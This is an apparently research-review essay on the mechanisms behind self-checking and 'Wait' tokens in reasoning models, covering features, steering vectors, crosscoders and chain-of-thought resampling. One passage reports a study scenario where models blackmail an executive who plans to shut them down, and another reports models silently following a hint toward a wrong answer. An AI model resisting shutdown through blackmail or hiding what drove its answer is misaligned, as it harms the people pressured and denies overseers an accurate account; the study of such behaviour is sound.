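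It is easy to read too much into these shares. The training text was 71 percent mathematics, 21 percent code and 8 percent science, so technical features were bound to be common. A feature can also correct a trivial difference, such as the reasoning model's MLP writing the same information in a slightly rotated direction, so a feature for commas doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned anything about commas.

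Hu and colleagues then added each class to the hybrid with template features, and separately removed each class from the full adapter.

| Class | Features | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning habits | 16,200 | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
| Technical subjects | 64,500 | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

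They conclude that the language and technical features disproportionately affect accuracy, while the reasoning features disproportionately affect length. This holds for the ratio of the two effects. But the reasoning features also had the largest effect on accuracy, despite being far fewer, and the smaller differences in accuracy could be chance. I would not infer from this table that the reasoning features mostly add padding.

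### The graph behind one "Wait"

The main example is a problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the sum of all bases $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

$b + 7$ must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

After about 1,100 tokens, the model wrote that the sum is 70, which is right. Its most likely next token was "Wait".

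Hu and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this token. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the adapter features and the output. Unlike the graphs for Haiku, it has no nodes for what the base model's MLPs compute, though influence between nodes can pass through those MLPs. The graph therefore shows how the changes from training connect to each other through the base model.

Most of the influence on "Wait" came from features that directly promote hesitation words. Those features depended on very few other adapter features, mainly template features, and the rest of their input came from the text through the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the solution also made "Wait" more likely, which is consistent with the base model's induction heads continuing a pattern.

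The "70" had no significant influence. Hu and colleagues also found no adapter features that checked the answer or represented doubt about it. The graphs looked similar for a "Wait" in the middle of a solution and for one after the model came across a typo in the question. The researchers conclude that the changes from training trigger hesitation reflexively, using representations the base model already had.

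They add that the base model's MLPs may still do some checking. The example can't rule this out because its answer was correct, so a component that responds only to mistakes would have been inactive and would not appear in a graph of influences on "Wait". One could change only the 70 to 80 and see whether "Wait" becomes more likely and whether the wrong number influences it. With enough pairs like this, one could tell whether the model habitually hesitates after answers or is responding to wrong ones.

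### Removing and adding the hesitation features

To test the account beyond a few graphs, Hu and colleagues searched the whole adapter for both groups of features. They found 4,812 hesitation features, defined as those with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. The 811 template features bring the total to 5,623, or 2.5 percent of the adapter's features.

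| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 5.5 |

Removing both groups also cut response length by more than half, for instance from about 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on AMC 2023. Adding both to the hybrid restored about three quarters of the full length. Changing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

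Removing features that were chosen because they promote "wait" was bound to make "wait" rarer. It was harder to predict that the hesitation features would have so little effect without the template features. The template features are active only at the start of the text, so they probably signal that the model is in a conversation where it should think at length, a signal the hesitation features need for their full effect.

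When Hu and colleagues removed both groups, accuracy held up on MATH500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond but fell from 26 to 20 percent on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests. They ran each of its 30 problems ten times, so correct attempts fell from about 78 to 60 out of 300. A reflexive "Wait" could still be useful on a hard problem, because the text that follows may contain a real check. Self-checking does change some answers in gpt-oss, a larger model.

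All of these experiments used the adapter's copy of the reasoning model. The researchers also intervened on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B itself by adding a negative version of the selected features, at half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. Responses again became shorter, though accuracy fell somewhat more. The mechanism in the copy therefore seems to exist in the original too, but the evidence for that is cruder.

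A study of weights instead of features also found that removing a small part of the training change largely stops this behaviour. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on solutions from three families of teachers, restricting each change in the weights to 16 directions. The teachers in each family were blends, in different proportions, of a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers. Students whose teachers still reasoned at length shared five to eight of their 16 directions. Removing the shared directions cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2 and 10 percent of their former rate.

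But in many cases, removing random directions that accounted for as much of the change had nearly the same effect. Adding the shared directions to a student that gave short answers brought the words back, but the student rarely finished a solution. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence for a specific mechanism than the adapter experiments, where random features had much less effect.

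### Backtracking from a direction in the base model

Work on the Llama family independently supports the claim that hesitation relies on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had shown that adding a vector to distilled models' activations, or subtracting it, can make the models backtrack more or less often, that is, give up the current approach and try another. They computed the vector from the distilled models themselves.

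Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, instead took it from the base model:

1. Generate 300 solutions with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and have GPT-4o mark where the model backtracks.
2. Run the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same text, and average its layer 10 activity at positions 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.
3. Subtract the average activity at comparable positions in all the solutions.
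4. Add the resulting vector to either model's activity while it writes.

The vector made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as one computed from the distilled model's own activity. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (unrelated directions would give about 0). So reasoning training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

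When Ward and colleagues converted the vector into token scores, it did not raise the scores for "wait" or "but", so it doesn't work by promoting the word directly. The vector comes from activity before the backtrack begins, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. It could represent something like the end of a line of argument. A base model needs to represent this to predict text, and a reasoning model could use it as a cue to reconsider.

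It is unknown what the direction does represent. It is active throughout the text, often where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Adding random noise also produced "Wait" more often than one might expect, though less often than adding the vector did. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several signals that work together. They present the result as proof that such representations exist in a base model, not as a full explanation of backtracking.

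Nobody has shown that the vector in Llama and the hesitation features in Qwen belong to the same mechanism. A fairly direct test would be to compute the vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and check whether it activates the hesitation features. If it did, researchers would have identified both the vector and the features that training connected.

### Comparing models with a crosscoder

Most earlier comparisons of base and reasoning models used crosscoders. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single activity on a token but a separate output direction in each model, and the lengths of the two directions indicate which model the feature belongs to:

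$$\text{share of the reasoning model} = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{reasoning}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{reasoning}} \rVert}$$

If the lengths are 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the reasoning model, the share is 0.9, and the feature looks like a product of training. A share near 0.5 means both models use it.

With this method, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found features for self-reflection and for checking calculations, some of them in directions unique to distilled models. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, then estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They examined the 50 features estimated to raise it most and the 50 estimated to lower it most.

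Features specific to the reasoning model were more common among those that make "wait" less likely than among those that make it more likely. Strengthening some of the features that suppress "wait" made the model return to its first approach or move to a conclusion. Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often just made the model repeat the word. Training therefore seems to have added features that suppress "wait" as well as features that promote it, and a study that looks only for causes of "wait" would miss the suppressing ones. However, the examples of changed reasoning come from a single problem. On 100 problems from MATH500, three of four chosen features left accuracy within three points of the original 81 percent, and the fourth lowered it to 61 percent.

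Crosscoders can be wrong about which model a feature belongs to. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that their training favours shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. But Hu and colleagues point out that many features flagged as specific to one model represent concepts that both have. Adapters avoid this problem because all their features come from the difference between the two models, but they work only for a model and its further-trained version, and they don't describe what the base model computes.

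Despite this weakness, crosscoders can help test whether the hesitation result depends on distillation. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same data, once by imitation (SFT) and once by reinforcement learning. Imitation dropped many of the base model's features and added many specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning added few. The crosscoder's bias towards shared features applies to both methods, so it can't easily explain the difference.

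Shi and colleagues also identified a small set of features that seemed to help the reinforcement-trained model on unfamiliar tasks. Switching them off made it fail many questions, and strengthening them in the base model made it answer many correctly. But they used only questions that the trained model had got right and the base model wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. The result therefore means little without a comparison with random features.

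Whether imitation gives a student new features may also depend on when it happens. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and a teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that this gave the student no new features in any of three experiments. Over 98 percent of the student's frequently used features changed in activation frequency by less than a fifth. In one experiment, a feature for "Wait" became active 35 percent less often, close to the 34 percent difference between the original student and the teacher. But the student, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason from R1's solutions, so any new features would have appeared in that earlier stage.

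*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly finds that how much of a reasoning model's performance can be rebuilt from its base model depends strongly on whether the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning or distillation.

The hesitation features come from a distilled model, so they may be more numerous or more specialised than in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues already have an adapter for QwQ-32B but studied the features only in the 7B pair. The obvious next experiment would be to repeat the search and removals on QwQ.

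*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that reasoning training reorganises the model's dynamics globally, rather than making only local changes. It models a chain of thought as a sequence of hidden states that the model switches between. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training made these states and the switches between them more differentiated. The global and local accounts could both be right, because a small change in when the model writes "Wait" affects all the text that comes after it.

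### Reasoning or its vocabulary

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) object more generally to labels such as "reasoning feature". They argue that the usual search finds features for words that accompany reasoning. Researchers typically compare chains of thought with ordinary text and keep the features that differ most. Since chains of thought are full of "wait" and "let me", this method easily selects features for those words.

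The way researchers train features makes this more likely. Suppose a model's activity during reasoning has one component of size 1 that always accompanies "wait", and another of about the same size that varies with the content and is spread over 100 directions. The part along each of those directions then has a typical size of 0.1. A penalty that sets everything below 0.2 to zero keeps the "wait" component and removes about 95 percent of the content parts. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model.

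They then tested the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Inserting a few of the words most associated with a feature into ordinary text activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, they had another language model look for counterexamples, both ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. It found counterexamples for all 248, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

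This standard is demanding because a feature fails if a capable model can find a few exceptions within ten rounds. Many features with uncontroversial labels might fail too. Running the same procedure on features for French text or chemical formulas, for example, would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also say that their tests don't rule out reasoning spread over many features.

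This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the hesitation circuit, because Hu and colleagues define its features by the words they promote and don't claim that the features reason. It applies more strongly to the 9 percent of features labelled as reasoning habits. GPT-5-mini judged those from the passages where they were most active, and a feature that responds to "let me check" would look the same in those passages whether or not it had anything to do with checking.

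## Self-checking in gpt-oss and the influence of written steps

The check that follows "Wait" could change a distilled Qwen model's answer even if the model writes the word by reflex. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether checks affect answers by editing them in chains of thought from gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 as a pair of reasoning models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download.

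### Checks in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $N$ discs, the player moves the $N-1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The minimum is $2^N - 1$ moves (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026), so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

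On a task adapted from this puzzle, both gpt-oss models got about 95 percent right at high reasoning effort. The researchers found six main patterns in how the models looked for a solution, including analogy, human-like strategic planning, and systematic search. They then focused on the strategic passages, where the models' checks of their own work helped determine the outcome.

They edited these checks, correcting wrong ones and corrupting right ones. Suppose the model considers putting disc 3 on a peg where disc 2 is already on top. A right check would be "Disc 2 is smaller, so this move is illegal", and the corrupted version would call the move legal. The edits affected whether the final solution was right, so the checks influence the answer.

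The study's abstract gives no effect sizes, and the two kinds of edit are unlikely to be equally informative. Because accuracy is already 95 percent, corrupting a check can lower it far more than correcting one can raise it. A corrected check also gives the model a true fact about the puzzle, which might help wherever it appeared. Inserting the same fact as a plain remark, with no checking, would show whether the check itself matters.

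### Experts that affect checking

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same MLP in a given layer. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the token goes through only the few with the highest scores. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers has 128 experts and uses four per token, so the model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

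The Hanoi study used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component, and found a small set of experts that strongly affected checking. Combining the outputs of these experts could also make the model check.

Making a model check its work more often is different from helping it tell correct steps from incorrect ones. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested how well nine mixture-of-experts models, including both gpt-oss models, can tell them apart. They gave each model a worked solution up to a certain step and asked whether that step was correct. Their measure $M$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer "incorrect" minus that of "correct". They then replaced the router's scores with scores recorded on a different solution, called the donor.

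One test swaps the scores between a correct solution and a faulty one and measures how far each judgment moves towards the other's label:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta M_{\text{correct solution}} - \Delta M_{\text{faulty solution}}\right)$$

This can mislead. Suppose $M$ is −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the faulty one, and the swap only makes the model less sure, so that the values become −1 and +1. The changes are +1 and −1, and $T$ is 1, as if the scores had carried information about the error. The stricter test keeps the solution fixed and compares two donors:

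$$D = M_{\text{faulty donor}} - M_{\text{correct donor}}$$

If the swap only makes the model less sure, both donors have the same effect and $D$ is zero.

When Du, Rossi and Hu swapped the router's scores in every layer, $T$ was positive in all nine models, but $D$ was reliably positive only in gpt-oss-20b. Swapping the experts' combined output in a single layer gave a positive $D$ in five models, and swapping the residual stream did so in eight. The choice of experts therefore seems to carry little of the verdict in most models, even though a simple classifier could predict from the router's scores whether a step was correct.

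This doesn't contradict the Hanoi study, which used the experts' outputs to induce checking. One of that study's two models is the exception. But the Hanoi experts need a similar test. If they help detect errors, copying their activity from a passage with an illegal move should make the model reject a move more often than copying it from a passage with a legal one.

In a much smaller model, attention heads seem to be important for checking. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's R1 recipe to train a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and traced its self-checking to a few heads. Heads and experts could both take part, since a model has to retrieve what it is checking and evaluate it. But the models and puzzles differ too much for these results to establish a shared mechanism.

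### Why the text belongs in the causal diagram

An expert that is active during a check can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the words the model writes, such as "illegal" instead of "legal", and every later forward pass then reads those words. It can also change the activity stored at that position, which later attention heads read even if the words stay the same. A diagram of internal components alone would leave out the first path:

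expert → written check → next moves → answer

One can separate the expert's direct effect on accuracy from its effect through the written text by patching it twice, once letting the model continue freely and once forcing it to keep the original text. If accuracy fell from 95 to 65 percent when the model continued freely but only to 90 percent with the original text, most of the effect would pass through the text. Attribution graphs of single steps can't show this path because they treat all the earlier text as fixed.

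Following every path would take an enormous amount of work. The table compares a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small with a 7,000-token text in gpt-oss-120b, counting all the experts in a layer as one MLP. The 7,000-token length is realistic, since OpenAI plots the length of gpt-oss's responses to AIME problems on a scale marked from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

| | GPT-2 small, 15 tokens | gpt-oss-120b, 7,000 tokens |
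|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs at one token | 156 | 2,340 |
| Heads and MLPs over the whole text | 2,340 | 16,380,000 |
| Pairs of an earlier and a later token | 105 | 24,496,500 |

gpt-oss-120b happens to have as many components at a single token as GPT-2 small has over the whole prompt. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching each component once at every token would take 23 seconds in GPT-2 small and nearly two days in gpt-oss-120b.

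Two days would be manageable, but those patches measure only the effect on the next token. Measuring the effect on the answer requires the model to write the rest of its solution again after each patch. At 30 seconds per continuation, this would take more than 15 years, and it would produce only one continuation per component, which is too few because the model's output is partly random.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

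Treating each sentence as a unit makes the problem much smaller. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, build on the method from *Thought Anchors*, which compares a model's answers with and without a given sentence. They measure a sentence's importance as

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{a different sentence}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

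where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities.

Suppose a model working on the Tower of Hanoi writes "Disc 2 is smaller, so this move is illegal." With the sentence in place, it solves the puzzle in 80 of 100 continuations. The researcher then cuts the text just before the sentence and generates another 100. In 50 of these, the model immediately writes something with much the same meaning, so they don't show what happens without the check. The other 50 begin differently:

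| Continuations | Number | Solved | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 (80%) | |
| Different sentence | 50 | 25 (50%) | 0.22 |
| – the check appears later | 30 | 18 (60%) | |
| – the check never appears | 20 | 7 (35%) | 0.48 |

The simple estimate is that the sentence adds 30 percentage points, but in 30 of the 50 continuations the model makes the same check later anyway. Comparing the original with only the other 20 gives a difference of 45 points.

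Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until a sentence's content stays out of the text. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they recompute its importance using only texts without that content. The recomputed figure may be biased, because these texts are not a random selection. For example, a model that has lost track of the discs may be less likely both to make the check and to solve the puzzle.

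They tried the method on a scenario in which a model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. In the four reasoning models tested, sentences about self-preservation took the fewest attempts to remove (about one to four) and had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Under the simple measure, all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important.

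Resampling can also reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked chains of thought in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of each chain. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as the portions grew, so the hint had biased many small steps instead of causing one obvious mistake. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when the prompt included the hint.

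### An equation for each sentence

Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, a 200-sentence text requires 20,000 continuations, and the result covers only each sentence's effect on the final answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that estimates how each sentence affects every later sentence without generating new text.

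It removes one sentence at a time and measures how probable the model finds each later sentence, exactly as originally written. It then fits one structural equation for each written sentence $t$:

$$\text{score}_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, x_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, y_\tau + u_t$$

The score is the average log-probability of the tokens in sentence $t$. Each $x_s$ is 1 if sentence $s$ of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and each $y_\tau$ is defined the same way for an earlier sentence $\tau$ of the solution. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the estimated influences, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ covers everything else. With five sentences in the question and 200 in the solution, the basic version needs 205 forward passes on altered texts.

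The result is a table of influences between sentences. It could show that "98 + 7 = 105" depends on an earlier "7 × 14 = 98", a connection that the graphs of single steps leave out. Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Its rankings predicted the effects of altering the text better than those from the masking method in *Thought Anchors*, by up to 15 to 30 percent on GSM8K, depending on the model.

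Adding up separate influences goes wrong when two sentences give the same result. Removing either one has little effect because the other remains, so both get weights near zero, even if the model needs one of them. A version that uses more compute also removes pairs of sentences, but its equation still adds the influences, so it can't represent cases where either sentence is enough. Removing a sentence also leaves a gap in the argument that the model might never have produced itself.

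### From the last step to the answer

Sentence-level methods don't show how information moves inside the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied part of this movement in three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They found attention heads in the middle layers that attend from the final answer back to the chain of thought. As the model writes its answer, the focus of these heads often moves through the reasoning in order, and many of these trajectories end near words such as "wait".

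Since attention doesn't prove influence, Zhang and colleagues also patched activity between pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model's two solutions differed in length and format, so they padded them to equal length and gave them the same closing phrases. They then copied the residual stream from one solution to the other at the token where the reasoning states the answer. In the example they show, this closed up to about half the gap between the two questions' logit differences.

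Patching this token had less effect in later layers, while patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect at about the same depth. This fits the idea that middle-layer heads carry the conclusion forward, though the experiment patched the whole residual stream, not the heads. The effect was larger when the reasoning and the answer put the result in the same kind of box, perhaps because the repetition activates induction heads.

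The patched token already contains the answer, so the experiment traces how the model copies a conclusion and leaves open how the model reaches it.

### Writing after the answer is settled

Much of a chain of thought may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off each text after every sentence, closed the model's thinking there and made it answer at once. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

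$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, this increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settles on its answer abruptly. The boundary came after 43 to 68 percent of the tokens, depending on the test. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, it came after only 13 to 23 percent. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so these figures come from cases where writing one helped.

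*The Termination Circuit* reports a similar result for Qwen3-1.7B. On most of the GSM8K problems the model solved, its answer was fixed about halfway through its thinking. The paper traces the decision to stop thinking to a few MLP layers near the end of the network.

Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary in gpt-oss-20b by slightly changing some of the numbers in its solutions to AIME 2025 problems and making it answer again. The table shows how often its answer stayed the same.

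| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the first case, everything after the boundary was deleted, so the model had only the corrupted text to work from. In the second, it still had all the intact text before the boundary. Even so, changing half the numbers after the boundary changed 28 percent of the answers, so the later text can affect the answer.

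Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. This text often includes passages that cast doubt on the result or recheck it. A check that overturns an answer will usually come before the boundary, because the boundary is where the final answer takes over, so the checks after it are mostly those that left the answer unchanged. These later checks had no effect on the outcome, but they might have had one if there had been an error. One could test this by putting an error just before the boundary and seeing whether the later checks correct it.

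Checks also seem to help more when a model is still undecided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." after a model's first attempt. On GPQA questions, where the models were weakly committed to their answers, accuracy rose from 0 to 40 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 10 to 62.5 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B. On a deduction test where Llama was strongly committed, its accuracy fell from 87.5 to 65 percent. Each test had only 40 questions. Both starting scores on GPQA were below the 25 percent or so expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from the models finally giving an answer in a readable form.

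### Steps that look important and steps that are

Reading a self-check is a poor way to tell whether it affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from one solution to a geometry problem. A check for a possible error in the problem setup left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged. A check for a possible error in the coordinates of point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent.

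Their measure, called advantage, is the chance of reaching that answer with the step in place, minus the chance just before the step:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the step. The model continues the text 50 times from each point to estimate both chances. An estimate near 50 percent then has a standard error of about 7 points, so small jumps between neighbouring steps could be noise. Du, Hoyle and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts across the whole text and count a step as consequential if they are at least 95 percent sure that it moves the chance by more than 10 points.

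In Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. When other language models were asked to pick out these steps from the text, the best one, with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the estimates allowed. Models trained for this task did much better on solutions with wrong answers, reaching about half the possible score, but they reached only 10 to 20 percent on solutions with right answers.

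This is a warning for any study that selects checks by their wording, including studies of gpt-oss. However, the main results come from a small model with its thinking mode off, and a step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. Advantage measures how much writing a step changes the model's chance of success, compared with what the model was likely to do anyway. If a model would work out 7 × 14 in every continuation, writing "7 × 14 = 98" doesn't change that chance, but the solution may still fail without it. Removing the step's content tests whether the model needs it.

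The effect of written steps on the answer also depends on whether a hint stays in the prompt. When Du, Hoyle and colleagues added a hint suggesting an answer to questions about moral judgments, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. The hint stayed in the prompt, so it could keep the answer fixed whatever the model wrote. When Macar and colleagues removed their hint from the prompt, the text written under its influence changed the answer.

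### When an edit changes the computation

All experiments that edit a chain of thought assume that the model treats the edited text as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that gpt-oss-20b often doesn't. They used additions such as 111 + 435, which the model solves in steps: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They changed one digit, for instance turning the 511 at the start of the second step into 611, and looked at what the model wrote next.

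On average, the model's next result followed the altered number only 39.3 percent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. The model often noticed the error, however, so these results don't necessarily mean that the written steps are mostly for show. When the researchers let it continue freely and read 60 of the continuations, it had openly corrected the error in 44 of them. In eight others, it ignored the mistake and gave the right answer anyway.

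Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects a wrong number and stops relying on it. To test this, they replaced the model's attention patterns at the second addition with patterns recorded on other problems.

| Attention patterns during the altered step | Result follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From problems with an altered step | 14.7% |
| From problems without an alteration | 73.3% |

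When the model had to attend as it does in an ordinary solution, it mostly used the altered number. The middle row shows that holding attention fixed is not enough to produce this result. So the model probably depends on its previous sum in ordinary solutions, and the edit itself makes it switch to another way of finding the answer. This resembles what backup heads do, except that here a single wrong digit triggers the switch.

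Copying in the altered number's activity usually changed the result at layers 5 to 19, but usually not at earlier or later layers. When the intervention is early, later layers may still detect the inconsistency and redirect the model's attention. By the late layers, the model may have already read the original number.

The Hanoi study is open to this objection because it inserts words into the model's text. If gpt-oss detects a corrupted check and works around it, the study underestimates how much the model normally relies on checks. The edit could also create a new effect, for example by making the model treat its whole plan as unreliable. The answers changed, so the edited checks can affect them, but the size of the change may not accurately reflect the effect of ordinary checks.

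Resampling avoids much of this problem because the model generates the replacement itself. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues compared sentences they wrote themselves with sentences of similar meaning selected from the model's own continuations. The researchers' sentences had no effect on the next few lines in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for the model's own. Only the model's own sentences had large and consistent effects on the final decision.

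The advantage is less clear in mathematics. On problems from MATH, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2 percent of cases, compared with 32.3 percent for the model's own sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a sentence the model didn't write fits more easily. The Tower of Hanoi is closer to mathematics than to a decision about blackmail, so edited checks may work reasonably well there.

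Choosing among natural continuations also reintroduces selection bias. If a model writes wrong checks mostly when it has already misread the puzzle, its solutions will be worse after wrong checks even if the checks have no effect. Starting every continuation from the same point removes differences in the earlier text, but the chosen sentences can still differ in ways other than their verdicts.

For gpt-oss, one could combine the two approaches by cutting its Hanoi solutions just before a check and generating many continuations. Comparing the success rates of continuations with right and wrong verdicts on the same move would give one estimate of the check's effect. Editing only the verdict in some of these texts would give a second. If the natural and edited checks changed the success rate by similar amounts, the objection would matter little for this task. If the edited checks had a much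 smaller effect, fixing the attention patterns as Kang and colleagues did would show whether the model was ignoring the edited checks.
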